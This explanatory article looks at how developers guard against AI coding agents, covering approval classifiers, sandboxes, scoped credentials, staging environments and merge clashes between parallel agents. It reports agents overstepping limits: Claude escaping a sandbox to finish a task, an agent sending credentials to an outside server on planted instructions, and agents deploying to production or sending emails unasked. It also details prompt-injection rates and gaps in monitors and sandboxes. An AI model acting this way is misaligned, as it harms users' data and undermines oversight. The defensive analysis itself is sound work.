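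A stricter classifier misses fewer overstepping actions but blocks more ordinary ones. The classifier works in two stages, and the quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of overstepping actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. For an agent that sends the classifier 500 ordinary commands a day, that would mean more than 40 wrongful blocks, compared with about two when both stages are used. After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. A much stricter classifier would therefore bring back the permission prompts it was meant to replace.

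Many of those 52 cases were found because an employee had refused the action at the prompt or somebody had flagged it afterwards. So people do catch dangerous commands, at least at a company whose staff know a lot about agents. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for anyone who had switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

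The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database turned up in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the company's safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, so the percentages aren't rates of harm in ordinary work. If the system flags more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode's percentage falls even when the amount of harm is the same. Developers also chose their own mode, and those working on production may have preferred manual approval, which Anthropic advises for such work.

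Outside tests add some support, though Anthropic arranged them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded. That second result reflects the models' own resistance more than automatic approval, since on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approval checks at all.

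Cursor has made the same change to its code editor for the same reason. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading after enough repeated prompts. Cursor's classifier can open files in the project before it decides, because the wording of a command may not reveal what it does. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Cursor's users now get few prompts, but the figures don't measure how many dangerous actions the classifier misses.

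### Which decisions to keep for a person

Anthropic advises developers to review high-stakes production changes by hand, even though people in one experiment approved most dangerous commands. But the advice applies to a few decisions that the developer knows are important, rather than to one hidden among dozens of routine ones. No experiment has yet measured how well developers handle these rare, important prompts on their own projects. Developers reject 39% of plans, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they handle such prompts well.

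On the booking site, the developer might have the agent ask permission only for deployments, deletions and anything that touches the live database, which could mean a handful of prompts a week. The agent could also state beforehand which database a command will change, how many bookings it will affect and how to undo it. The developer should check which database it is themselves, because an agent that has mistaken the live database for a practice copy will state the wrong database as fact.

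A second developer helps less with permission prompts than with pull requests, because each prompt appears only on the screen of whoever started the agent. Developers can share permission settings, though. Wu and colleagues found that the amount of freedom people gave their agents varied far more between developers than between kinds of work. They recommend that teams agree on which actions may go ahead, which need approval, and who checks the effects. Without such an agreement, one developer's permissive settings can put the production database at risk if their laptop can reach it. They also recommend keeping a log of what the agents did, which only 20% of the developers they surveyed had. A colleague who reads the log can spot and replace a password that an agent shouldn't have used, but only after the agent has used it.

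Of the developers who said what would make them give agents more freedom, 34% wanted firmer limits, such as permissions and protection for sensitive data. One wanted to decide what an agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action". Willison drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's announcement and resolved to work harder on running agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. An agent can't use a password that isn't on the laptop, even if a person or classifier fails to recognise a dangerous command.

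## What does running the agent in a sandbox prevent?

A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do through its actions. How much harm it prevents on the booking site depends on which files, network destinations and credentials the developer lets the agent access.

### Files

Claude Code's built-in sandbox lets the agent's shell commands write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. If the agent gets a path wrong while removing old files for the discount feature, it can't delete another client's website. It can still delete the booking site's code, so the developer needs a copy elsewhere.

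The limits on reading are much looser. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read most of the machine, including files of passwords and keys. They also inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Codex can also read files almost anywhere on the computer by default (Wiesen, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*). A developer who turns on either sandbox without changing its defaults may therefore leave the production password readable.

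In Claude Code, the sandbox's rule against reading a file applies to shell commands but not to the agent's own file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. Safnet's *Sandboxing for YOLO Safety* (2026) points out that denying the file-reading tool may not stop the agent from printing the same file with a shell command. It is simpler to keep the production password off any machine the agent uses than to block both ways of reading it.

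### Network destinations

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect directly to the internet. They go through a proxy, a program that relays connections, which checks each destination against a list of approved sites that starts empty. Suppose a web page about coupons tricks the agent into sending a configuration file to a stranger's server. The agent may have had a good reason to read the file, so limits on file access wouldn't help, but the proxy can block the connection.

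Network limits can also protect the live bookings table. Most database programs don't use the proxy, so they can't connect from inside this sandbox. An agent that found the production password and tried to add the discount column directly would get an error.

For its internal use, OpenAI lets Codex connect to a list of expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The booking site's list could contain just GitHub, the service that supplies software packages, and the payment company's test system.

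Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send the developer's login keys to an attacker, and without file limits, it could change the system around it to get network access.

### Credentials

A developer can keep a credential outside the sandbox or give the agent one that permits very little. In the first case, the agent's commands receive a meaningless placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key in requests to approved sites. Anthropic says Claude Code can do this if the developer sets it up, and Starknet describes the same technique in Docker Sandboxes, a free tool for running agents. If the agent follows a planted instruction to publish the key for the booking site's email service, it publishes only the placeholder.

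Hiding a credential from the agent prevents theft but not misuse. An agent that can't see the email key can still use it to email all the guests about a discount that doesn't exist yet. Preventing that requires a key with fewer permissions.

Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, recommends credentials for test systems and a tight budget for any key that can spend money. When he wanted Claude Code to experiment with deployments at the hosting company Fly, he set up a separate organisation there with a $5 budget and gave the agent a key that worked only inside it.

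For the discount feature, the agent needs only the payment company's test key and the password to a practice database of invented bookings. If it alters the wrong table, or runs tests that empty the database first, no guest loses a booking. Limiting the agent to these credentials probably protects the booking site more than the other two limits do, because it still works if the agent gets past both.

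### Five places to run the agent

The developer in safnet's account hosts a volunteer-management application on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. After asking Claude Code to investigate a production error with permission prompts off, the developer realised it might have been using their Azure login before too. They tried moving the work into a Linux environment on the same Windows computer, but commands there could still use the login. A conventional virtual machine seemed too much work, and Claude Code's own sandbox wouldn't cover their other agent, GitHub Copilot. They chose Docker Sandboxes and were satisfied after two weeks, though they hadn't tried the alternatives.

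McQuaid helps maintain Homebrew, a widely used installer for Mac software, and dislikes using Docker on a Mac. In *Sandboxes and Worktrees*, he describes using sandvault instead, which combines the Mac's own sandbox with a separate user account that has no administrator rights. The agent can't delete his unsaved files or use his GitHub token on sensitive projects. It could still leak his code, but that code is already public.

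| Where the agent runs | What it protects | Effort | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The developer's private files and logins | Creating an account or installing a tool such as sandvault | Data sent over the network, unless a firewall blocks it |
| Built-in sandbox | Files outside the project from changes, and data from unapproved sites | None in Codex, one command in Claude Code | Secrets the agent can still read, and tools that run outside the boundary |
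| Container | Everything on the laptop except shared folders | Installing Docker and adapting an example | Flaws in the system core it shares with the laptop, and leaks of anything inside |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate system core | High by hand, low with Docker Sandboxes | Changes to shared folders and misuse of supplied credentials |
| Hosted machine | The whole laptop | A subscription and a connected GitHub account | Leaked source code and bad code sent to the project |

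These options overlap. Codex on Windows, for example, builds its sandbox from separate user accounts. Wiesen's first version discouraged network use through settings that ordinary programs follow but any program could ignore. The current version runs commands under an account that the Windows firewall blocks from the internet.

The built-in sandbox is the easiest to start with, but Anthropic doesn't consider Claude Code's version sufficient for fully unattended work because it covers only shell commands, and the agent's file tools and add-ons run outside it. The other four options can isolate the whole agent, so they are better suited to overnight work. Willison prefers a hosted machine because the worst outcome there is that someone steals the source code or the agent pushes bad code to the project. Stolen source code would matter more to a company with a secret product than to the developer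 of a small booking site.

### A sandbox with a key to one project

In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee describes a complete setup from August 2026 that one person can copy. He uses Docker Sandboxes, which gives each agent a small virtual machine and by default allows connections only to common coding sites. His main worry is that if an agent working on a hobby project uses his normal GitHub login, a prompt injection in that project could get the agent to read his secret work projects.

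Lee creates a GitHub token that works for a single project and expires. The agent can use it to read and change the code, issues and pull requests, and to read the results of automatic checks. He hasn't yet needed to give any agent more access than this.

Next, Lee makes two copies of the project and a sandbox for each, so that two agents can work at once without overwriting each other's files. He saves the token separately in each sandbox. Docker's instructions suggest using one GitHub credential for all sandboxes, but Lee advises against this because every agent would then have access to the whole account.

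Lee also gives the agents a key for signing their commits, the saved steps in a project's history. GitHub accepts this key as a signature but not as a login, so the key doesn't give access to any other project. The commits carry the name "Micah Lee (agent)", so anyone reading the history can tell his work from the agent's. In a trial, Claude added a line to the project's description, signed the commit and opened a pull request in 30 seconds without asking permission. Lee reviewed the change and merged it.

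With this setup, an agent that went wrong on the booking site could damage that project but not the developer's work for other clients. The fresh copies also don't usually contain production passwords, because developers keep those in files that they leave out of version control. The safnet developer uses a fresh copy for the same reason.

The token still gives the agent considerable power over the one project. On GitHub, permission to change a project's code generally includes permission to merge, so the agent could merge its own pull request unless a rule on the main branch prevents it. If every merge deploys automatically, the agent could then release an unreviewed discount to guests without a production password. The developer can prevent this by deploying by hand with a credential kept outside the sandbox.

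### The case for a boundary

Willison's argument for sandboxes starts from prompt injection. In the October 2025 talk that prompted the Hacker News thread, he warned about agents with what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content an outsider may have written, and a way to send data out. Anyone who can get text in front of such an agent may be able to make it send them the data. Willison advises developers to assume that this person controls everything the agent does next.

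On the booking site, an attacker could use the agent to steal guest records if it holds those records, reads outside pages to look up coupon designs and has an open internet connection. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. The agent needs to read outside pages for its research, so the developer can replace the guest records with invented ones or restrict where the agent can send data.

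Willison rejected using other AI models to detect planted instructions because this doesn't work every time, and concluded that a sandbox was the only credible solution. Models have since become much harder to trick, as Trajectory Labs' failed attempts showed, but an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that in one test about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but 5–6% of attacks did when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

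Willison's position has softened a little. In November he wrote that Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic checks appear to work well. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) now argues for a sandbox because it "doesn't depend on any model's judgment". That matters most to developers who use cheaper models or run one on their own computer, because those models make more mistakes and are more likely to follow planted instructions.

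Anthropic argues more broadly that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model that has found an unexpected way to finish its task, or an outside attacker.

In February 2026, the company tested what could happen when a user is careless. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code instructions that looked like a colleague's routine ones but also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes found nothing unusual because the request came from the user. Blocking access to the credentials file or blocking the outgoing connection would have kept the credentials from being sent.

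Anthropic also reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts would more often concern something outside the sandbox. This should help with approval fatigue, though the figure measures interruptions rather than accidents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within Codex's sandbox. Both companies benefit when customers let agents run for longer, but whether or not their figures are accurate, an agent can't leak a password that isn't in its sandbox.

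### What gets through

An agent in a sandbox can still write bad code into the project. When the developer starts the site in an ordinary terminal to try it, that code runs outside the sandbox with the developer's own access.

Developers themselves also let some commands run outside the sandbox, because some ordinary tools don't work inside it. Docker fails in Claude Code's sandbox, and so do most programs that connect to a database. On Linux, sandboxed commands can't directly reach a database running elsewhere on the same laptop. Anthropic's remedy for all of these is to list the command as an exception, so that it runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full access.

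On the booking site, the tests need the practice database, so the developer makes a sandbox exception for the command that runs them. If the configuration still points at production, the tests can cause the worst accident, emptying the live database, just as they could before the developer turned on the sandbox. The developer can avoid this by putting the practice database and the agent in the same container or virtual machine, where the tests need no exception.

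A sandboxed agent can also leak data through approved websites. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox checks the destination's name but by default doesn't inspect what the agent sends there. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub can let data out, yet an agent that opens pull requests needs GitHub. In Anthropic's own products, boundaries have failed at channels the company had deliberately allowed and in components it had built itself, while the established isolation software held. A small team is therefore better off using a well-tested product than writing its own sandbox.

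A capable model may also try to escape the sandbox. Anthropic has seen Claude escape one to finish a task, apparently to be helpful. Other limits should still be in place if the agent gets around one, which is another reason to keep powerful credentials away from it.

Isolation also makes the agent's work harder to watch. Many companies install security software that monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour. When Anthropic put its Cowork product in a virtual machine, that software could no longer monitor what happened inside. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs later, but they can't use them for live monitoring. A solo developer may not have such software, but still needs a way to find out what the agent did. INNOQ (2026) describes a Docker Sandboxes dashboard where developers can inspect network traffic, and Willison's prototypes log network requests. On the booking site, a request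 to an unfamiliar address would be worth investigating even if the proxy had blocked it.

### Is it too much work for a small team?

Small teams have some reason to see sandboxing as a burden. Lee admits that his setup takes many steps, although most are needed only once per project. Sandboxes can also interfere with how people like to work. The Starknet developer likes to follow an agent's changes in a graphical code editor, but found that Docker Sandboxes works only with agents that run in a terminal.

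The benefit can also be hard to see. The safnet developer couldn't remember refusing a single permission request in 2026 and found nothing worrying when spot-checking the logs. In September 2025, Willison listed three options for running an agent without permission prompts: use a sandbox, use someone else's computer, or take the risk. He observed that most people take the risk.

That objection has weakened as the tools have improved. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Agenten-Sandbox* that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all now have a built-in sandbox. Willison's simplest prototype takes two commands to start, and Eclipse Enclave, a free open-source tool, starts an agent in a container with one. Even the virtual machine that the safnet developer considered too much work now comes ready-made in Docker Sandboxes. Most of the remaining effort goes into choosing credentials, as Lee's instructions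 show, and no tool can do all of that because only the developer knows which password gives access to the live bookings.

However, a built-in sandbox may be off by default. In late 2026, Codex's sandbox is on by default, blocking network access for commands and limiting changes to the project and temporary folders. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it enforces these limits on macOS, Linux and Windows. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a developer who accepts the standard settings gets auto mode's classifier but no sandbox.

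Claude Code's sandbox may not run even when it is turned on. It doesn't work directly on Windows, and on Linux it needs extra software. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A separate setting makes Claude Code stop instead, and anyone relying on the sandbox should use that setting.

### The discipline a sandbox needs

A sandbox is infrastructure by the test that Meiklejohn's steel bar suggested, but the developer still has to switch it on and leave it on. Codex has a single option that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. According to Trębacz and colleagues, some users switch to full access out of frustration with constant approvals. A sandbox that blocks too much ordinary work can lead a developer to turn off both safeguards.

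Perhaps more often, the developer widens the boundary a little at a time. They might approve a new website and choose not to be asked again, which keeps it open in later sessions, or make an exception for a command that won't run in the sandbox. OpenAI recommends a narrow rule for one kind of command over broader access, but even narrow rules accumulate. One setting can also weaken another. If a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox and then turns off permission prompts entirely, commands can connect to sites that aren't on the approved list, unless the developer has also made the list strict.

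This still takes less discipline than reviewing code or answering prompts. The developer makes a few decisions when setting up the project and a few more when something doesn't work, instead of staying alert through hundreds of commands. They can make those decisions when rested and look through the exceptions once a month.

Every developer on a team has to keep the boundary in place. A team can store a container's configuration with the code so that everyone starts with the same limits, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code doesn't require anyone to use the container. Taking the production password off every laptop helps more, because the safety of the bookings then doesn't depend on each developer using the container.

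A team of any size should test the sandbox before relying on it. Anthropic suggests having the agent, rather than a developer, attempt things the sandbox should block, because commands that developers type themselves usually run outside it. On the booking site, the agent could try to create a file in the developer's home folder and connect to a website that isn't on the allowed list. If either attempt succeeds, the developer should fix the settings before giving the agent any work.

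## When do one developer and a larger team need a test environment before deployment?

A sandbox that passes this test still doesn't check the discount itself. Somebody has to use the changed site before the guests do, and a test environment lets them do that. It mainly guards against harm from the code. Unlike an agent sandbox, it doesn't stop the agent from reaching production.

### Four places to try a change

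The simplest test environment is the developer's own laptop. After the agent adds the discount box, the developer starts the site, books a room and enters a code. Some people who work alone check nearly everything this way. Umans' *Shipping Solo With AI Agents Without Reading the Code* describes Ben Tossell, who doesn't present himself as a traditional engineer. He reads the agent's messages but not its code, runs the program, and has the agent fix whatever breaks. He keeps running into silly bugs, though, and would like more automated tests that go through the whole product as a user would.

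A staging copy runs the whole product on a server much like the production one, and the team shares it. A preview is a temporary copy that runs a single pull request at its own web address. In a gradual release, the change goes into production but reaches only a few users at first, such as the guests of one hotel, and the developer switches it off if errors appear. This tests the change on real users rather than in a test environment, but some developers prefer it to staging.

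| Where people try the change | What they can see that the diff doesn't show | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Whether the page works when someone uses it | Differences between the laptop and the server |
| Shared staging copy | Whether the merged changes work together on a realistic server | Real traffic, and faults that depend on data the copy lacks |
| Preview of one pull request | How the change looks and behaves, even for people who can't run the code | How it combines with other open changes |
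| Gradual release | What real guests do, with real data | Rare faults, until enough guests have used it |

Real Python gives two examples of what staging can reveal and a laptop can't. Staging can expose a mismatch between the code and the version of a database or outside service that production uses. Rehearsing a migration there on a recent copy of the production data also shows how long the site will be down and whether the developer can undo the change.

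### Changes that pass alone and fail together

The number of people on a project matters because two changes that each work alone can break the product when combined. Suppose one agent renames the "price" column in the bookings table to "room_price" and updates all the code that uses it. Another agent adds a page that shows each hotel its monthly revenue, using a database query that reads "price". Both agents' tests pass, because the first agent's copy of the code no longer uses the old name and the second agent's copy still has the old column. Since the agents edited different files, Git, the program that combines their work, merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the revenue page then fails for every hotel.

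Reading the diffs one at a time is unlikely to catch this, since each is correct for the version it started from. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes the same problem on her team at Google. A teammate renames something in a shared file, and another developer's agent, still working from yesterday's version, writes code that calls a function that no longer exists.

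Other clashes produce no error. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one change speeds up a service by storing a copy of each price and clearing that copy whenever the ordinary update function changes the price. The other change adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database, so the stored copies are not cleared. After the merge, a price falls from 100 to 80 in the database, but the service still returns 100. On the booking site, every page would appear to work while showing guests last week's room rates.

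Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) point out in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* that n changes in progress at once form n(n−1)/2 pairs that might clash. If each writer has one change in progress, two writers have 1 pair and six have 15. A lone developer who merges each change before starting the next has none. Work on the revenue page would then start from a version that already had the new column name, so an ordinary test run would test the two changes together.

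A lone developer loses that advantage by running agents in parallel. Five agents working on the same project form 10 pairs, as many as a team of five people. If the developer also edits the code by hand while they run, there are six writers and 15 pairs. Three developers running three agents each have 36 pairs in total. Two people who take turns, each starting from the other's merged work, have no pairs. The number of simultaneous writers is a better guide than the number of people.

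Changes waiting for review count too. If an agent working alone overnight leaves six pull requests, all based on the previous evening's version, it has also left 15 pairs. Such overlap is common in public projects. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) analysed the 33,596 agent-written pull requests that Duma and colleagues also studied, and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another one in the same project. Nearly all of those pairs came from two runs of the same agent product. A developer who falls behind on review therefore has more combinations to worry about as well as more code to read.

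Some developers avoid conflicts between agents' changes by running each agent in a separate project, which works as long as the projects don't depend on each other. Christoph Nakazawa, who builds JavaScript tools and a strategy game, works on three to six projects at a time but usually runs only one agent in each. He writes in *Modern Engineering Values* that he is ineffective with several agents in one project because he still reviews the code, and unrelated changes slow him down.

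### How often do they clash?

Most pairs of simultaneous pull requests are harmless. Subramanian and colleagues studied about 577,000 such pairs and found that only 7.38% changed any file in common. At that rate, a developer with five agents would have less than one pair that shared a file on average, though changes to a small project may overlap more.

Git reports the most obvious conflicts, where two changes edit the same lines or one edits a file that the other deletes. When Xu and colleagues tried to merge one pair of changes from each of several hundred projects, 19.8% of the pairs from the same agent product conflicted in this way. These conflicts take time to resolve but rarely reach users unnoticed, because somebody has to resolve them before the merge can finish. Xu and colleagues also describe two kinds of conflict that Git doesn't detect. In one, the combined code no longer builds,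 and in the other, it builds but behaves wrongly. *Early detection of collaboration conflicts and risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) found the same problem in nine open-source systems before agents arrived, with developers' conflicts also appearing later as failed builds and tests.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents' changes clash silently. Xia and colleagues first took pairs of pull requests that people had already reviewed and merged into Django, a popular web framework, and had agents redo each task separately. Only one of 834 runs produced a failure that appeared when the two changes were combined. They then built tasks in which one change altered code the other relied on, and 105 of 108 runs failed. The first figure is probably too low for unreviewed work, because the original developers may have removed clashes before merging. The second is far too high because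 the researchers created the clashes deliberately, and they say it doesn't estimate how common the problem is in practice.

The best evidence from daily work is older and comes from a large company. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) covers nine months of changes to Uber's mobile apps. A clash meant that a change worked alone and the changes before it worked together, but combining them all broke the build or the tests. The chance of a clash was 5% with two simultaneous changes to the same part of the code, and 40% with 16. Changes to unrelated parts would clash less often, so five agents working all over the booking site should have fewer clashes than these figures suggest. But tests miss some faults, so the true rate within one part of the code may be higher.

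In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents built overlapping features and could message each other as they worked. Agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both features working in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both. On a smaller set of tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Messaging reduced conflicts in the text of the code but not the overall failure rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values the code should use.

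Those models are now well out of date, and Khatua and colleagues chose features that were likely to conflict. Newer results are mixed. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares a single agent with a main agent that delegates work to other agents. The group did better on one project, but on another it passed 46% of the tests for the features examined, while the single agent passed 66%. In some runs, the main agent edited a part that another agent had written, and at least five previously passing tests then failed.

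### Testing the combination

A developer with five agents can merge their changes one at a time instead of testing all ten pairs separately. They merge the first change, update the second to include the new main version, rerun its tests, merge it, and repeat for the rest. Each change is merged only after it passes alongside all the earlier ones, which also covers clashes that occur only when three changes are combined. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* describes a setting that blocks any pull request that isn't up to date with the main version, so the check no longer depends on the developer remembering to do it.

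This takes time because the changes must go in one at a time. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculated that at Uber's scale, with a thousand changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, the last change would wait more than 20 days. But if the booking site's tests take ten minutes, the four repeat runs for five changes add only 40 minutes. Busier teams can use a merge queue, which tests each change together with the ones ahead of it. According to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*, private projects can use its merge queue only if they belong to an organisation on the Enterprise Cloud plan, so a solo developer with a private booking site would normally do the queue's work by hand.

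Agents can't yet be relied on to manage a whole queue of pull requests. *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on deciding which pull requests in a queue to merge and in what order, when some conflicted or worked only together. The best model scored 66.6% on groups of related changes, compared with 53.1% for the best simple rule that took changes one at a time and merged those that passed the visible tests. Only 8 of 324 runs got an entire queue right.

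The rule's low score also shows that passing tests can be a weak guarantee. Merging in order catches only the clashes that the tests cover, and the stale room rates would go undetected unless somebody had written a test for them. Some clashes appear only when people use the system, and *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) reports that automatic checks for them still miss a significant share. Somebody therefore needs to use the merged site, and a staging copy of the latest main version is suited to this. Previews are less useful here because each shows one pull request, so five previews can all look right even though the merged site is broken. The developer can avoid this by updating each pull request before looking at its preview.

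### What else changes with more people

A solo developer can judge most changes on their own screen. On a team, a designer may need to see the new checkout page, and a colleague in support may need to learn how the discount works before guests ask about it. Neither is likely to run the code, but both can open a link to a preview. The provider prev.sh suggests sending such links to testers, sales staff and clients too. The hotel owner who knows the tourist tax rules could open the preview, enter a discount code and check the bill. This can partly make up for not having a second person to read the code, so a lone developer with clients may want previews as well.

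Developers who share one staging copy can end up queuing for it. It holds only one version of the product at a time, so if one developer is testing refunds on it, another who loads a half-finished calendar may ruin the test. Signadot, which sells a way to avoid the queue, argues that agents make it much longer and gives the example of 50 engineers who planned for at most 150 pull requests a day and now get nearly 1,000. A team of three will rarely have a queue that long, but if each developer runs several agents, the team can easily have a dozen changes waiting for the same copy.

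As a team grows, each member also understands less of the product. A solo developer who changes how cancellations work may remember that the revenue page counts them. On a team, the person making that change may never have opened the revenue page, and the person who wrote the page may not see the diff. If both use the same staging copy, the page's author can notice that last month's revenue looks wrong. Umans, which sells environments for this purpose, argues that checking code by using the product suits solo developers because one person can remember what the product is for, but isn't enough once other people have to share that understanding.

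A staging copy is not enough if the team can't keep the main version working. Boonstra's team split one huge pull request into several that depended on each other, and one of them got stuck waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the main version was broken, staging was unusable, and nobody could test the product as a whole.

### When one developer needs one anyway

A developer who works alone, finishes one change at a time and has no users can usually do all testing on a laptop. Once the product has users, four things make a separate test environment worthwhile, even for one developer.

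A developer needs a test environment when testing can change users' data, as when trial bookings on a live site take real rooms. One is also needed when a product has nowhere to deploy except production. Venture Crane's *Staging Environments for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran an ordinary deployment command during a development session and put its work straight into production because there was no other destination. A staging site provides a safe destination, but the developer also has to make it the default and keep production credentials away from the agent. Bradley's *Replit AI* lists laptops with direct access to the production database among the warning signs for any business.

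Changes to stored data are another reason to use a test environment, because rolling back the code doesn't undo them. Running a migration on a copy of the data first lets the developer see how it handles incomplete records, such as a booking from 2023 with no price.

Payments and emails also can't be taken back. Boonstra asked an agent to create a button. The agent clicked it as a test, without being told to, and triggered an old email program with no safeguards, which sent false messages to 50 colleagues. The harm happened during testing, and a test environment connected to the real email service would not have prevented it. The test copy of the booking site needs the payment company's test key and an email setup that delivers every message to the developer. Replacing the guests' addresses too is safer, in case one of these settings is wrong.

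The production server may differ from the developer's laptop. Meiklejohn's concert app worked until it ran on a server without time-zone files. A developer who has had a fault like this once has good reason to test later changes on a server that matches production.

### The months after the first users arrive

Osmani bases how much review a change needs on its blast radius (how much a failure would affect), how long the code will live, and how many people need to understand it. The same variables can guide decisions about test environments. The blast radius determines whether a project needs one at all. The lifetime of the code determines whether setting one up is worth the effort, which it isn't for a prototype the developer plans to throw away next week. The number of people affects which kind to choose, since previews and a shared copy are mostly useful when someone else has to look at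 the change.

The booking site might begin as a weekend experiment with invented hotels, where all three are low and a laptop is enough. Then one real hotel signs up, and a few months later there are six hotels and a second developer. Osmani calls the stage when a project first gets users "the dangerous middle", because people seldom notice it at the time. They keep their solo habits a few months too long, and then something goes wrong. On the booking site, no single change would have made it obvious that the developers needed a staging copy.

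It therefore helps to decide in advance when to add each environment. The developer could plan to have a separate copy running before the site accepts its first real booking, and previews before a second person joins. Waiting until the need is obvious probably means losing a booking first. Setting up everything at the start would also be a mistake. Osmani warns that a large company's process only slows down a two-person prototype.

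### Does production teach more than staging?

Some experienced engineers think staging environments are overrated. According to the newsletter Refactoring, keeping one similar to production in data and equipment is difficult and expensive, and the extra step slows releases and groups changes together. A staging environment that has drifted from production can also give false confidence. Flagsmith's *Is it time to delete your staging environment?* describes a migration that passed automated tests and worked several times in a staging environment identical to production except for its data. The migration failed in production because the data differed, and the service went down for 44 minutes. Flagsmith sells feature flags, which developers use to release changes gradually, so it benefits if readers agree that staging is overrated.

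The best-known case for testing in production is Majors's *I test in prod* (Increment, 2019). Majors argues that every deployment is a unique combination of code, servers, users and time, so some faults can appear only in production. In May 2019, Honeycomb's engineers tested an operating system upgrade for their servers and tried it on staging, but it still failed in production. The failure came from jobs that ran on the hour, and the engineers had tested new servers starting up during only 50 of the 60 minutes in an hour. She doubts that much more preparation would have been worth the time.

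Increment's *Center stage*, which defends staging, concedes that a copy can't reproduce how real users behave or how many will turn up, but argues that it can reproduce everything else. Flagsmith's failure was one that a copy could reproduce. Realistic data was missing, and a rehearsal on a recent copy of the production database would probably have exposed the problem. Such a copy contains the guests' personal details, though, so the developer should remove or replace them before an agent or a client can see it.

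Majors also writes that responsible teams test both before deployment and in production, and that people tolerate the least risk close to user data and billing data. Most of the booking site involves these two kinds of data.

Her method also suits busy products better than quiet ones. Suppose the developer releases the discount to one hotel that takes five bookings a day, and the fault affects one booking in a hundred. On average, the first guest will run into it after 20 days. Honeycomb's engineers can watch a new version handle a great deal of traffic within an hour, but the developer of a small site may learn little from a week of gradual release. A gradual release can still limit the damage, because only one hotel's guests pay the wrong price and the developer can switch the discount off. But the fault is easier to catch on a copy, where the developer or an agent can make a hundred unusual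 bookings in an afternoon.

### What it costs in 2026

As of 2026, hosting services offer much of a staging setup ready-made, while much of the older advice assumed a company with staff to run its servers. According to Real Python, Heroku has a named staging stage, from which the developer moves the exact version they tested into production. Render and Railway redeploy a staging copy from its own branch of the code, and Fly runs it as a separate app. GitHub and GitLab can keep separate passwords for staging and require a person's approval before a deployment. With prev.sh, one command creates a preview that deletes itself after three days.

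The database is harder to copy than the code. *How to Set Up Preview Environments* (Iacullo, 2026) describes three ways to give each preview its own data. Previews can share a database server but use separate tables, start from a snapshot of existing data, or each have their own database server. Sharing a server is usually cheapest, but one badly written query can slow down every preview. A snapshot provides more realistic data, and a separate server best prevents a mistake in one preview from affecting the others. The booking site's database may be small enough for the developer to choose whichever option is most convenient.

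Agents can also do much of the setup. Nakazawa says that small teams now build a lot of the infrastructure that large technology companies have had for years. At StrongDM, a team of three engineers had agents build imitations of six outside services. A solo developer can ask an agent to write the staging configuration and a script that fills the copy with invented guests. They should check the database address in that configuration themselves before anything runs.

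## Which safeguards would have stopped the accidents on record?

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. He worked without a developer, using Replit, an online service whose agent writes, runs and publishes apps. The app's trial and live versions shared one database, so there was only one database address to check. SaaStr admits in its account of what followed that nobody there had imagined the two versions sharing a database.

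Enough is known about his accident and two later ones, at the rental-software company PocketOS and at Amazon, to ask of each whether anyone had a diff to review, what the agent could reach, and which single safeguard would have been enough.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

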